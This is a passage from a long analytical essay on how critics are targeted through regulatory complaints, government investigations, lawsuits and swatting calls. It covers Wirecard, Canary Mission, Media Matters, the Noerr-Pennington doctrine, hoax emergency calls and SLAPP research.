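Wirecard denied the reports and said it was the victim of market manipulation. It said short sellers, who borrow shares and sell them in the hope of buying them back more cheaply, were working with the newspaper. In mid-February its lawyers told prosecutors in Munich that someone was also trying to extort money from the company by threatening it with more hostile coverage, this time from Bloomberg. The prosecutors passed this on to BaFin.

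On 18 February BaFin banned investors from opening or increasing short positions in Wirecard for two months. It had never done this for a single company's shares. BaFin said the uncertainty about Wirecard threatened confidence in the wider market, but many investors took the ban as a sign that the regulator believed the company. In April BaFin filed a criminal complaint against two Financial Times journalists, Dan McCrum and Stefania Palma, and several short sellers on suspicion of market manipulation.

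The newspaper kept reporting on Wirecard, and in October 2019 it published documents suggesting that much of the company's profit was fake. Special auditors could not confirm that the disputed business existed. In June 2020 Wirecard said that €1.9 billion it had claimed to hold was missing (Gulf Times, *EU watchdog slams Germany for lapses in Wirecard fraud*), and it filed for insolvency a week later. Prosecutors dropped the case against the journalists that September.

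BaFin had a legal argument for what it did. Someone who trades on advance knowledge of a damaging article may be breaking the law even if the article is true. BaFin had seen suspicious short selling shortly before publication, and German law requires it to report suspected market manipulation to prosecutors. But the short selling was evidence about the traders, not the journalists. Journalists have to question sources and the company before they publish, so news of an article can leak without them plotting with traders.

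BaFin officials told the German parliament's committee of inquiry, which reported in June 2021, that they had taken the extortion story seriously because it came from prosecutors. The prosecutors said that they had only forwarded what Wirecard's lawyers told them, and that it was BaFin's job to assess whether it justified a ban. Germany's central bank had told BaFin that it did not see sufficient grounds for one. Wirecard probably deceived both BaFin and the prosecutors about the extortion, but each was also careless in assuming that the other had tested the story.

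The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) published a review of German supervision in November 2020. It found deficiencies in the German authorities' independence from companies and from the government, according to ESMA's *Q&A Fast Track Peer Review Wirecard*. ESMA also noted that BaFin's controls had failed to detect that some of its own market-abuse staff were trading Wirecard shares. The review covered only the enforcement of financial reporting. Giegold, then a German member of the European Parliament, pointed out that it omitted the short-selling ban and the complaint against the journalists. ESMA had issued a favourable opinion on the ban in 2019.

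### Canary Mission and immigration enforcement

Canary Mission is an anonymously run website that profiles people it says promote hatred of the United States, Israel and Jews on university campuses. In March 2025, US immigration officials used it to find foreign students and academics who had joined pro-Palestinian protests. The details came out in a lawsuit against the government by the American Association of University Professors and the Middle East Studies Association. Judge William Young heard 15 witnesses that July and ruled in September.

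According to Young's ruling in *American Association of University Professors v. Rubio* (2025), the intelligence office of Homeland Security Investigations, part of the immigration enforcement agency ICE, was told to review everyone listed on the Canary Mission site. Peter Hatch, who led the office, could not recall who gave the instruction and had not heard of Canary Mission before that month. The list was so long that he moved analysts to the review from units working on counterterrorism, cybercrime and trade.

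| Stage | Number of people |
|---|---|
| Profiles on Canary Mission | Over 5,000 |
| Intelligence reports on protesters | About 100–200 |
| Referrals to the State Department by June 2025 | More than 10, fewer than 50 |
| Recommendations sent to Secretary of State Marco Rubio | About 15–20, nearly all approved |

The numbers are different officials' recollections, and some people in the later rows were identified through sources other than Canary Mission. Hatch testified that more than 75% of his unit's referrals began with names from Canary Mission, according to The Forward's *The Trump administration used Canary Mission to target students*. Officials could revoke a visa without asking Rubio, so the last row leaves some cases out.

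The analysts wrote reports on less than 5% of the people on Canary Mission's site. They set aside US citizens, who cannot be deported, and people whom they could not identify or connect to a protest. This screening mostly tested whether the government could use a name, not whether Canary Mission had described the person fairly.

Hatch said that his office did not treat Canary Mission as an authoritative source and verified its information independently. He testified that if the site claimed a student had written an antisemitic article, analysts checked whether she had written it but did not decide whether it was antisemitic. Hatch said such judgements belonged to other officials. Andre Watson, who signed the letters referring people to the State Department, testified that he did not make those judgements either. John Armstrong, the State Department official who reviewed the letters, had never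 received guidance on what counts as antisemitism and relied on what he considered a common understanding of the word.

The agency could move fast. On 6 March, according to Young, analysts completed a report on Mahmoud Khalil, a permanent resident and former Columbia University student. It listed no criminal history and included an article from Canary Mission. The next day Watson signed a referral letter connecting Khalil with a protest where others had handed out Hamas flyers. On 8 March Armstrong recommended that Khalil be made deportable, relying only on the letter and the report. Rubio agreed, and agents arrested Khalil that evening. Three days later the White House press secretary claimed that Khalil had distributed Hamas flyers himself, although the investigators had no evidence that he had.

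Government lawyers denied any policy of deporting people for their opinions, and one called it "a product of the imagination" of the plaintiffs, according to NewsNation's *Judge finds Trump policy targeting pro-Palestinian campus activists unlawful*. Hatch said investigators dropped most leads and followed a procedure in place since at least 2019, First Amendment Watch reported. He also testified that nobody had asked him to review protest activity before 2025. Both statements can be true if the government used an old procedure for a new purpose. Officials had a legitimate interest in finding anyone who had threatened Jewish students or given money to Hamas, but they could have looked for that conduct directly.

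Young found that Rubio and Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem had set out to chill noncitizens' speech, in violation of the First Amendment. Bloomberg Law's *Trump's Student Deportation Policy Ruled Unconstitutional* explains that, in his account, they picked a few people to frighten the rest. He did not find a plan to deport everyone with pro-Palestinian views, and he made no finding on whether Canary Mission's profiles were true.

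This is the clearest example of an agency that was willing to act. In January 2025, before Hatch had heard of the website, President Trump promised to find and deport foreign students who had joined what he called pro-jihadist protests. Officials wanted names, and Canary Mission had more than anyone else. It may not have sent them in, since anyone can read the site. Without Canary Mission, other groups would probably have supplied some of the names. Betar, a right-wing Jewish group, told the Associated Press that it had given officials its own list of foreign students and academics, with Khalil at the top. But some less prominent people may well have been investigated only because they had a Canary Mission profile.

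In January 2026 Young declared the policy unconstitutional and set it aside. He also ordered that, if the government changed the immigration status of certain members of the two associations, courts should presume that it was retaliating for the lawsuit. To qualify, members would have to show that they had belonged to one of the associations during the case, that their immigration status had not expired and that they had committed no crime since the September ruling, according to Associated Press' *Judge warns Trump administration from changing plaintiffs immigration status* (2026). An appeals court has suspended this protection.

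Both sides appealed. In August the associations asked the appeals court for an injunction, saying the government was still enforcing the policy (Eakin, 2026, *1st Circ. Asked To Stop Student Removals For Palestine Speech*). The government filed its final brief on 29 October, and *American Association of University Professors v. Rubio*, a page by the plaintiffs' lawyers at the Knight First Amendment Institute, lists the case as waiting for a hearing date.

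### The investigations of Media Matters

In November 2023 the watchdog group Media Matters reported that advertisements for Apple, IBM and other brands were appearing next to pro-Nazi posts on X. X sued, claiming that the group had manipulated the platform to produce those pairings. Stephen Miller, an adviser to Donald Trump, who was then out of office, publicly urged state attorneys general to investigate the group. According to ACLU of the District of Columbia's *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission*, the attorneys general of Texas and Missouri responded by opening investigations, citing suspected fraud, and making onerous demands of Media Matters. A consumer-protection inquiry could have been proper if the group had faked its findings and used them to raise money.

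Media Matters asked federal judges in Washington to stop both investigations, arguing that they were retaliation for its speech. Someone who claims retaliation has to show that the Constitution protected their speech, that the government did something serious enough to deter an ordinary person from speaking again, and that the speech was the reason. The judges found that Media Matters was likely to prove all three and blocked both states' demands. An appeals court upheld the order against Texas on 30 May 2025.

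Ten days earlier, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law, had sent Media Matters its own demand. The FTC said it was investigating whether advertisers had illegally agreed to boycott platforms. According to the D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, the FTC wanted the group's budgets, its studies of advertising on social media, and the data and code needed to repeat them. MediaPost's *Court Preserves Block On FTC Probe Of Media Matters* reports that the FTC also asked for documents about other organisations, including the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which X had sued separately.

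Judge Sparkle Sooknanan blocked the FTC's demand to Media Matters in August 2025, finding that the agency had probably acted with "retaliatory animus". The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, which campaigns for limited government, called it almost unheard of for a court to step in before an agency had tried to enforce such a demand. Agencies normally have to ask a court to enforce one, and the FTC argued that Media Matters should have waited until then to challenge it. Media Matters said that the demand was disrupting its work and discouraging others from dealing with it.

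In October, the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to leave the order in place. The dissenting judge, Justin Walker, called the evidence of retaliation "sparse", and the FTC warned that the ruling could undermine government investigations more generally, according to *Appeals Court Backs Media Matters in FTC Subpoena Fight* in Today's General Counsel. The FTC's worry is reasonable, because almost every company under investigation has criticised the government at some point, and many would like to shift the inquiry from their own conduct to the agency's motives.

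*DC Circ. Digs Into FTC Rationale For Media Matters Probe* (Dreid, 2026) reports that the judges were openly sceptical of the FTC's position at the appeal hearing on 13 April 2026. Within about a week, the FTC withdrew its demands to Media Matters and two other groups. It said it had settled related claims against major advertisers, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Drops Ad Boycott Data Demands Made to Media Matters, Others* (2026). Those settlements show that the FTC's boycott theory went beyond Media Matters, but not that the FTC needed the group's budgets. Media Matters has called the outcome a complete victory.

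On 1 May Media Matters cited a new Supreme Court ruling that it said confirmed its right to go to court early. The ruling favoured an anti-abortion pregnancy centre that had fought a subpoena from New Jersey's Democratic attorney general, so the same protection is available to critics on the left and the right.

Courts could act in these cases partly because officials had said so much in public. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had described his targets in political terms, and Trump had announced his plans for student protesters over a month before officials began reviewing Canary Mission's profiles. An official who wanted to punish a critic but kept quiet about it would leave a judge much less evidence.

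### The right to complain

The AAUP and Media Matters sued the officials, not the people who had identified their members or demanded an inquiry. The Noerr-Pennington doctrine, which protects petitions to the government, makes it very hard to hold such people liable in the United States.

The doctrine began with a dispute between railroads and truckers. The railroads had paid for a publicity campaign in favour of laws that would hurt the trucking business, and had published some of the material in the names of supposedly independent groups. The truckers sued under antitrust law, which forbids companies to conspire against competitors. In *Noerr* (1961), the Supreme Court ruled for the railroads, holding that people have a right to ask the government for a law even if they want it to ruin a rival. The Court confirmed in *Pennington* (1965) that the doctrine covers requests to officials, and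 in 1972 extended it to requests to courts and regulatory agencies. Judges have since applied it to many kinds of claim besides antitrust.

A petition loses its protection if it is a sham. The test for lawsuits comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Professional Real Estate Investors, Inc. v. Columbia Pictures Industries, Inc* (1993). A hotel in Palm Springs had been renting videodiscs to its guests to play in their rooms, and film studios sued it for infringing their copyright. The hotel's owners answered that the suit was a sham meant to suppress competition. In his opinion for the court, Justice Clarence Thomas set out two requirements:

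1. The suit must be objectively baseless, meaning that no reasonable litigant could realistically expect to win it.
2. The person who filed it must have meant to harm a competitor through the process itself, for example through delay and expense, whatever the result.

A court considers motive only if the suit fails the objective test. The studios had lost their copyright claim, but the law was unsettled and they had good reason to sue, so the doctrine protected them regardless of their motive.

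Under this test, an accuser is liable only if the accusation was implausible and the accuser did not want the agency to act on it, so even a false accusation escapes liability if it was plausible. The quarry company's file on Lind would also be protected, because her accounts really were late. A court would therefore never consider whether the company sent it to keep her busy before the planning hearing.

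This rule is generous to people like the quarry's directors. *Noerr-Pennington Safeguarding the First Amendment* (2014), an article in a legal journal, stresses how narrow the exception is. But the Wirecard case shows why a rule based on motive would be worse. The short sellers who attacked the company stood to make money if its share price fell, and some plainly disliked its managers, but they were right. If a hostile motive were enough to make an informant liable, a company like Wirecard could sue the people best placed to expose it and use discovery to find out who else had talked.

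Some courts relax the test when someone files a series of complaints. They ask whether the person filed them as a matter of policy, without regard to merit, so one lucky success among many failures does not protect the rest. Courts disagree about deliberate lies. Several deny protection to people who mislead an agency that is deciding a case on evidence, but are more tolerant of falsehoods in political lobbying. The doctrine doesn't prevent the government from prosecuting people who knowingly lie to a federal agency, though prosecutors must first identify them.

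### Should anonymous tips count for less?

An official can ask a named informant how she knows what she claims and check whether she has made false accusations before. The informant also has something to lose if she lies. These safeguards are missing when a tip is anonymous, and the sender could be a rival, a former spouse or the person who sent an earlier tip.

On the other hand, the best-informed people often have the strongest reasons to stay anonymous. Pav Gill, the Wirecard lawyer who was the whistleblower behind the Financial Times's reports from Singapore, did not reveal his identity until 2021. An agency that ignored unsigned letters would lose informants like him, and it would not stop liars from signing false names.

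In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), an anonymous caller had told the police that a young man in a plaid shirt at a particular bus stop was carrying a gun. Officers found him, searched him and found the gun. The US Supreme Court unanimously held the search unlawful because the caller's description had helped the officers find the right person but gave them no reason to believe that he was armed. Hatch's analysts had a similar gap in their evidence when they confirmed that a student had written an article but not that it was antisemitic. The decision governs police searches, so it did not stop the analysts from writing their reports.

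Agreement between several tips can also mislead. Hatch said his office had received information on the same protesters from more than one source. That would strengthen the case if each source had seen the conduct firsthand, but activist groups read each other's websites and may have copied the names.

The SEC lets informants who want a reward stay anonymous if they act through a lawyer, who knows who they are and can pass on questions. They have to identify themselves before the SEC pays. EU law lets each country decide whether its agencies must accept anonymous reports. It protects whistleblowers who reasonably believed what they reported, whatever their motives.

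A tip's anonymity should probably count against it only when an agency wants to do something that burdens the person it names. Reading the tip and comparing it with the agency's own records does that person little harm. Before the agency demands her documents, calls her employer or arrests her, it should have some independent evidence of the wrongdoing itself. If the charity regulator received an unsigned version of the file on Lind, it could look up her accounts and the extension it had given her, and close the matter before she heard of it.

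## Swatting and the emergency response

Accusations made in emergency calls get less screening than those made through any other channel. A charity regulator can look up Anna Lind's accounts before contacting her, but a dispatcher who hears that Lind has shot her husband and is holding her daughter hostage has no time for that kind of check. The police set off on the word of a stranger, and Lind finds out when armed officers surround her house.

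The US cybersecurity and infrastructure agency, CISA (2024), advises emergency call centres that a hoax may be hard to recognise at first. After callers had threatened more than 350 American schools and colleges within a year, University of Washington Police explained in *False alarm swatting calls and AI assisted scams* that officers had to treat each threat as real until they knew otherwise.

### The dispatcher's decision

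Whether to send the police depends on the chance that the call is real (p), the harm that a response prevents if it is (H), and the harm that a response does if the call is false (h). Sending them is right when

p·H > (1 − p)·h

Suppose that H is 1, for one life saved, and h is 0.001, for one death in every thousand false calls. Expected lives saved and lost are then equal when p is about 0.1%. If 99% of such calls were false, 1,000 responses would save ten lives and cause about one death, so the dispatcher should still send officers every time.

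Nobody knows the real value of h. The Week (2024) reported that at least two innocent people had died because of such calls, one from being shot by officers and the other from a heart attack. That is probably well under one death per thousand calls, but many other people suffered injuries or lasting trauma, and officers at a false emergency cannot attend a real one. Even if h were ten times as high, police should respond to any call with more than about a 1% chance of being real.

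The caller can also partly control H, since a more horrifying story makes a response look more urgent. A call centre therefore can't help Lind much by requiring stronger evidence before it sends anyone.

The police have much more control over h. They could arrive just as fast but keep their distance, look for signs of violence, phone the house and give Lind time to come out. Suppose this cautious response cuts h to 0.0001 but prevents only 95% of the harm in a real emergency, because officers go in later. The table shows lives saved minus lives lost per 1,000 calls.

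| Share of calls that are real | Full armed response | Cautious response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2,000 | −0.5 | 0.4 |
| 1 in 100 | 9.0 | 9.4 |
| 1 in 10 | 99.1 | 94.9 |

With these invented numbers, the cautious response is better when fewer than about 1.8% of calls are real. Above that, the delay causes more deaths than the restraint prevents. Most reports of a shooting are probably much more likely than that to be true, so police would need some reason to doubt a particular call before holding back.

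Caution is better whatever the odds, though, if it doesn't slow the response. In August 2025 someone reported gunfire near a library at the University of Kentucky. Police arrived within two minutes and quickly confirmed on the campus cameras that there was no threat, so the university never sent an alert, according to WTOP's *College campuses nationwide rocked by dangerous ‘swatting’ incidents* (2025). Police can rarely use cameras to check inside a private house.

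### The death of Andrew Finch

On 28 December 2017, police in Wichita, Kansas, surrounded a house after a caller claimed he had killed his father and was holding relatives hostage there. Andrew Finch, who lived in the house, stepped onto the porch without knowing why the police had come. Officers told him to put up his hands. When he dropped them, an officer shot him dead.

The caller, Tyler Barriss, was in Los Angeles and had no connection with Finch. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Sentenced In Deadly Wichita Swatting Case*, Casey Viner asked Barriss to swat Shane Gaskill after Viner and Gaskill fell out over the video game Call of Duty. Gaskill noticed that Barriss was stalking him online and dared him to go ahead, but gave him the address used in the call, where Gaskill no longer lived.

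Barriss pleaded guilty to making a false report that resulted in a death, to cyberstalking and to conspiracy, as well as to dozens of other hoaxes. In March 2019 a federal judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison, the minimum under his plea agreement. Prosecutors believed it was the longest sentence anyone had received for swatting. Viner got 15 months for conspiracy and for trying to erase his messages, according to Krebs on Security's *Man Who Hired Deadly Swatting Gets 15 Months* (2019). County prosecutors decided not to charge the officer.

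Viner's role resembled that of someone who funds another person's lawsuit, except that he needed no claimant with a real grievance. The dispatcher could not have known that Gaskill had moved, and sending police was reasonable given what the caller had said. The danger to Finch came from how the officers responded when he opened the door, and anyone else who opened it would have faced the same danger.

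### Officials, strangers and critics

Alan Filion, a teenager from California, made more than 375 swatting and threat calls between August 2022 and January 2024. He targeted religious institutions, schools, government officials and many private individuals. In some cases officers entered homes with weapons drawn and detained the people inside. Filion received a four-year sentence in February 2025. The U.S. Department of Justice's *California Teenager Sentenced to 48 Months in Prison for Nationwide Swatting Spree* gives his motives as "profit and recreation", and says he advertised his services and fees online.

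Filion also took part in a wave of swatting calls against US officials organised by an online group whose leader, Thomasz Szabo, lived in Romania. In December 2020, Szabo had threatened a mass shooting at New York synagogues, and the following month he had threatened an explosion at the US Capitol. Between Christmas Eve 2023 and early January 2024, the group targeted at least 25 members of Congress or their relatives, as well as cabinet officials, federal judges, journalists and the heads of law enforcement agencies, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Romanian Citizen Pleads Guilty to ‘Swatting’ Numerous Members of Congress*. One of the group's members boasted to Szabo of more than 25 swattings in a day. The group also targeted about 40 private citizens, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Man who swatted US elected officials pleads guilty in federal court* (2025).

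The group seems to have acted for amusement, although its list of victims looks political. Szabo told an associate to pick targets from both parties because "we are not on any side". Prosecutors argued that he and his followers found false emergencies more entertaining than ordinary online abuse because they could watch the results (Kunzelman, 2026, *Romanian man sentenced to prison for swatting spree*). Szabo pleaded guilty in June 2025, and a judge sentenced him to four years in prison on 29 April 2026.

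The callers who disrupted American universities in August 2025 also seem to have had no quarrel with their targets. The Center for Internet Security's *Information Sharing Following College Active Shooter Reports* concluded that a group called Purgatory had very likely made false reports about at least ten universities in five days. At Villanova University, near Philadelphia, an alert about a gunman sent people running for cover during events for new students. Villanova's police chief called the response the largest in the university's history, according to CBS News' *Juvenile charged with swatting call at Villanova University, other institutions in Pennsylvania*.

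In April 2026, federal prosecutors charged a juvenile over swatting calls made in August 2025 to universities and other institutions. They alleged that the defendant belonged to the online group Purgatory and chose the institutions at random, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Charges Announced Against Member of Online Cybercriminal Group “Purgatory”*.

There is less evidence about attacks on critics. Brian Krebs, a journalist who investigates online crime, mentions in Krebs on Security's *Man Behind Fatal ‘Swatting’ Gets 20 Years* (2019) that he was swatted in 2013. The American author Patrick Tomlinson and his wife had been the targets of more than 40 false calls by July 2023, according to Tech Newsday's *FBI creates database to combat swatting* (2023). A caller also targeted SITE Intelligence Group, which tracks extremists and had published a report on people who sell swatting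 calls, but it is unclear whether the report prompted the call. People who write about criminals or attract persistent harassers are plausible targets for retaliation, but without the caller's messages or a confession, it is hard to prove that a call was meant to punish them for their writing.

Paid calls make this even harder. In 2023 one seller was asking $50 to have police handcuff a victim and search the house, far less than a lawyer would charge for a threatening letter. In September 2026 a 14-year-old in Florida told investigators that other people had paid him to make such calls, according to FOX 13 News' *Florida teen accused of making several swatting calls, setting vehicle on fire*. A paid caller may never ask why a customer chose a target. If a company paid Filion to swat a critic, that call would look much like the hundreds he made for fun.

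Some people encourage swatting attacks without paying for them. A British court jailed Callum Dare, a Welshman who helped run a site that publishes people's private details, although he had made no swatting calls. SC Media's *Man sentenced for role in swatting attacks* (2026) reported in July that he had compiled montages of emergency responses and shared them to inspire further attacks. One victim in the wider case was a Canadian programmer.

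The FBI says in a notice from August 2026 that swatters traditionally targeted people they disliked but have shifted towards schools, hospitals, transport hubs and other public buildings to cause fear or disruption. The notice gives no figures. If the FBI is right, critics make up a shrinking share of the targets, but the number of attacks on them may not have fallen.

### Synthetic voices

Barriss made his fatal call without AI. In 2023, Vice reviewed 35 recordings posted by the seller who charged $50 and found that all but two seemed to use an artificial voice. Police in Dubuque, Iowa, confirmed that someone had used a synthetic or automated voice to threaten a local high school. The voice could answer a dispatcher's questions almost immediately. Vice could not establish whether the seller used AI or some other speech program.

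The best recent figures come from the Public Safety Threat Alliance's *Public Safety Threat Report* (2026), based on a survey of emergency call centres between December 2025 and January 2026. It records 262 reports of AI-generated voices, which staff recognised by a robotic tone, flat delivery or odd phrasing. This method could wrongly include old text-to-speech programs, which also sound robotic, and miss good AI voices. Motorola Solutions, which promoted the survey as a joint project in a blog post by Kaine (2025), sells call-centre technology and so has a commercial interest in the problem.

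Sound effects can also make a false report more convincing. At least four of the August 2025 campus calls included gunshots in the background, according to WHYY's *After Villanova shooting hoax, fake reports of active shooters stir fear*. Synthetic voices let one person make more calls with less effort. The recordings and the survey can't show whether dispatchers believe those calls more often, but a caller hardly needs to be convincing when the response threshold is as low as 0.1%.

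### How good the counts are

The FBI opened a national swatting database in May 2023. The FBI (2023) said any police agency could choose to take part, so the database misses calls that local police never report. It held 129 incidents within about two months, according to ABC News' *FBI creates a national database to track swatting*, and more than 300 by September, according to WSMV's *A Tennessee congressman introduced a federal bill* (2026). A later FBI statement, posted online by briankrebs, gave a total above 550. Some of that growth may reflect more agencies joining. The FBI declined to release its figure for 2024, according to The Center Square's *FBI Won’t Provide Number of Swatting Call Incidents for 2024* (2025).

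News reports often repeat an estimate of 1,000 swatting incidents a year in the United States by 2019. Slashdot's *FBI Forms National Database To Track and Prevent 'Swatting'*, which reposts an NBC report, attributes the estimate to the Anti-Defamation League, a group that campaigns against antisemitism.

The call-centre survey suggests a higher number. Of its 766 respondents, 641 had dealt with at least one swatting call in the previous year and another 60 could not say how many they had received. Among those who could, 473 reported one to five calls, 100 six to ten, and 68 more than ten. Taking the lowest number in each range gives at least 1,821 calls, assuming each respondent represented a different centre and no two counted the same call. But centres with a swatting problem may have been more likely to answer, and the survey used a different method from the 2019 estimate, so the two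 figures can't establish a trend.

Counts of school swatting vary with the definition. KION cites one researcher who documented 731 swatting calls to American schools and universities in 2023, and a school-safety group that counted more than 446 false reports of active shooters at schools in the 2022–23 school year. The calls also come in waves, so a busy month can look like an annual trend. WSMV cites a database with 148 school incidents in February 2023 and 210 that March.

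### Checks by dispatchers

A call centre can attach a warning to the address of someone who has already been swatted. Suppose police have answered 40 false calls at one house and no real ones. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to estimate a probability from a run of identical results, gives a 1 in 42 chance, or about 2.4%, that the next call is real. It would take around 1,000 false calls in a row to lower the estimate to 0.1%. The warning should therefore change how officers approach the house, but not stop them from going.

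The New Mexico Public Education Department's *Characteristics of Swatting Calls* (2024) recommends calling the reported location to check the details. Suppose a resident would answer calmly in 80% of false alarms and in 10% of real emergencies, where a gunman might be forcing her to sound calm. A calm answer would then lower the chance that the emergency is real from 2.4% to 0.3%. In the earlier example, that makes the cautious response better, but someone should still go and look.

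A supervisor can make these checks while officers are on their way, so the checks need not delay the response. Getting the results to the officers before they meet the resident is harder. The call-centre survey found that many centres had no written procedure for swatting and that training was limited. The survey was meant to describe current practice and did not test whether centres with procedures had fewer injuries. The Kentucky response is encouraging, but it was a single incident and took place on a campus with many cameras.

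### Shared warnings and criminal laws

Reporting calls nationally can help investigators link hoaxes that look unrelated to local police. The FBI does not publish regular totals, so outsiders cannot tell whether its database has reduced attacks. The Center for Internet Security says that analysts at its own warning service observed some of the calls firsthand and warned police, and that one entertainment company avoided evacuating its public locations. But it charges members for this service, and nearly all the university incidents it studied still reportedly led to lockdowns, panic and serious disruption.

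Swatting was not a specific crime in most US states in early 2024, according to The Week's *Hoax callers menace thousands of people a year*. Prosecutors still convicted the callers they caught, using offences such as interstate threats, conspiracy and threats involving explosives. A federal bill introduced in 2026, the Preserving Safe Communities by Ending Swatting Act, would cover anyone who intentionally gives false information about a crime or danger that could reasonably be expected to cause an emergency response. Prosecutors would no longer have to fit a call into an older offence, but they would still have to find the caller.

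Long prison sentences have not ended swatting. When Barriss received 20 years, the US attorney in Kansas hoped the punishment would end the practice, but Filion began his 375 calls a little over three years later. There might have been more calls without the sentence, but several of the known callers were minors, who may not think much about prison terms or expect to get caught.

Imprisoning a prolific caller at least stops his calls, which in Filion's case averaged about 22 a month, but customers and friends can turn to someone else. Purgatory has been inactive since late 2025, but the Center for Internet Security's analysts have seen its members in similar groups.

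## How often the methods silence critics

Anyone who sues, reports or swats a critic can hurt her without silencing her. If the quarry company sues Anna Lind, it may win in court, she may delete her post, she may stop talking about the quarry altogether, and neighbours who watched the dispute may decide never to speak up themselves. Any of these four outcomes can happen without the others, though people often treat them as one. Gawker lost in court and closed down, but Lind could win and still never write about the quarry again. She could also delete one sentence and keep attending every planning hearing.

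The neighbours' silence is the hardest outcome to observe. Courts keep their judgments, an archive may hold a copy of a deleted post, and a researcher can ask Lind why she went quiet. But no record shows which neighbours were deterred from writing to the council, and most people who don't write never meant to. To measure this silence, a researcher has to estimate how much they would have said if the company had left Lind alone.

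### Canan and Pring's cases

Penelope Canan and George Pring, who coined the term SLAPP, set out to test whether such suits discourage people from taking part in politics. They collected 100 American cases in which someone had demanded money from private citizens or groups for lobbying officials or voters on a public issue. To find them, according to *Studying Strategic Lawsuits Against Public Participation*, they checked a small random sample of six trial courts' records from 1983, wrote to 975 public interest groups, searched the legal literature and publicised the project so that people would send them cases.

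In these 100 cases, 397 filers sued 772 targets and demanded $7.4 million on average. The suits lasted an average of 32 months, and targets won four-fifths of those that had ended. Both sides were mostly local individuals, which surprised Canan and Pring, who had expected to find powerful filers suing weaker targets. Many targets withdrew from politics, as the two had expected, but some became more active, for example by going to law school or winning local office.

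By 1990 the collection had grown to 241 cases. For *Political Claims, Legal Derailment, and the Context of Disputes* (1990), Canan, Satterfield and colleagues interviewed 93 people involved in 11 of these cases. They recorded who won the lawsuit and, separately, who won the political dispute behind it.

| Result of the lawsuit | Cases | Filer won the original dispute | Target won it | Split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
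| Target won | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Filer won | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Split or mediated | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Secret settlement | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Half of the targets who won in court still lost the dispute that had led to the lawsuit. In a case that went the other way, parents who had accused a teacher of occult practices in the classroom lost her defamation suit against them but won the original dispute.

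Canan and colleagues concluded that targets usually abandon their political claims, mostly because of the cost of defending themselves. The table supports a weaker claim, since each side won five of the original disputes. Even when the filer won the dispute, the lawsuit may not have been the reason. In one of these cases, the developer Charles Ruwart wanted to build 12 flats beside a Colorado lake. His neighbours asked a court to review the town's permission, but it dismissed their case because they had failed to include his company as a party. Ruwart then sued one group of neighbours for $1.6 million, partly to recover the cost of the delay and partly, he said, to "head them off at the pass". He lost that suit but built all 12 flats, probably more because of the neighbours' mistake than because of his lawsuit.

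The suits seemed to work best in narrow local disputes. Filers won the original dispute in only one of the five cases that began over broader issues, such as environmental protection, but in four of the other six. Critics in a larger controversy can get help from churches, national organisations or members of Congress, while a retired nurse complaining about one stream may get no such help. The researchers chose the 11 cases for their variety, so the figures can't be read as success rates, though the pattern is worth testing on a larger sample.

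### What targets said afterwards

Canan and Pring also surveyed people about their willingness to take part in politics. Canan and Pring (2005), in *Strategic Lawsuits Against Public Participation (SLAPPs), 1987-1990*, the archived version of their data, lists four groups:

- 50 people who had filed one of the suits
- 104 targets
- 56 people who had spoken out in the same disputes but whom nobody had sued
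- 58 politically active people who had never heard of SLAPPs

The 56 bystanders are the closest equivalent to Lind's neighbours. *Decentering the First Amendment*, Milner's 1997 review of Canan and Pring's 1996 book, says the survey described imaginary political conflicts and asked people whether they would get involved. The book reports that SLAPPs typically made victims less willing to take part, and that people who knew nothing of such suits were significantly less cautious.

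That result is weaker than it sounds. The researchers used a convenience sample, meaning the people they could reach. They found the 58 by asking targets to name people who were very active in politics, so this group may have been bolder from the start. People may also act differently in a real conflict than they say they would in an imaginary one.

Milner objects that the book gives no statistics for its central claim and explains away the targets who carried on. One of them became a consumer activist after a furniture store sued her for complaining about a late delivery. Another, who had revealed that a property company owed taxes, lost her house during a long ordeal but later hoped her story would inspire others to come forward.

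These examples show that a suit does not always end someone's public life, but temporary silence may be enough for the filer. If Lind keeps quiet for a year and then campaigns fearlessly, the quarry company may already have its permit.

### Surveys of journalists

Journalists are easier to find than private critics, and several organisations have asked them about threats. In September and October 2020, 63 investigative journalists from 41 countries who worked on financial crime and corruption answered a survey for the Foreign Policy Centre's *Unsafe for Scrutiny*. The Shift News' *Journalists are receiving legal threats at an alarming rate* (2020) reports that 73% of them had received legal threats over something they had published. Apart from the journalists' own countries, the UK was by far the most common source of these threats.

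These figures come from only 63 respondents. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) sent the survey to its members, who feature heavily in the results, according to ICIJ's *Threats, violence, trolling and frivolous lawsuits used to silence journalists* (2020). Its network had more than 260 reporters, so fewer than a quarter replied, even if all the respondents were members. Journalists who had received threats may have been more willing to reply, which would make the 73% too high. But a reporter who gave up investigative work after a threat was less likely to receive the survey.

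The 73% figure is the share of journalists who received threats. It doesn't show how many stopped reporting, since a journalist can get a lawyer's letter every month and still publish every story.

Newer surveys have similar limits. *Under Pressure* (2026), which covers security researchers and journalists, did not use a random sample. Its organisers expected people who had received threats to be more likely to answer, and were somewhat surprised that 23% of respondents had never been threatened over their work.

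Forbidden Stories' *Exclusive Global Survey* (2026) found that 88% of the threatened journalists it consulted had filed no complaint about the threat or had filed one without success. Official records of complaints would therefore miss many threats, though the combined figure doesn't show how many journalists filed a complaint. In the same survey, 68% said their attackers feared international journalistic investigations more than legal action or statements by campaign groups. Forbidden Stories has an interest in that answer because it organises such investigations, but the answer is consistent with the experience of targets who spoke out more after an attack.

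### Companies that fought short sellers

It is usually hard to check whether a silenced critic was right. Short sellers are an exception because they bet that a company's share price will fall, and anyone can later see whether it did. Lamont's *Go Down Fighting* studies companies that tried to stop short sellers with legal threats, lawsuits and investigations. Some companies also used technical measures to create a short squeeze, which forces short sellers to buy back shares at a higher price.

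An early draft of a study covered 270 companies that publicly fought short sellers between 1977 and 2002, according to Investment Executive's *If short sellers take heat, maybe it's time to bail out*. Their shares lagged the market by 2.34% a month over the following year. The published version puts the abnormal return, the part that general market movements don't explain, at about −2% a month. After 12 months, that would leave investors roughly 22% worse off than they would normally have expected.

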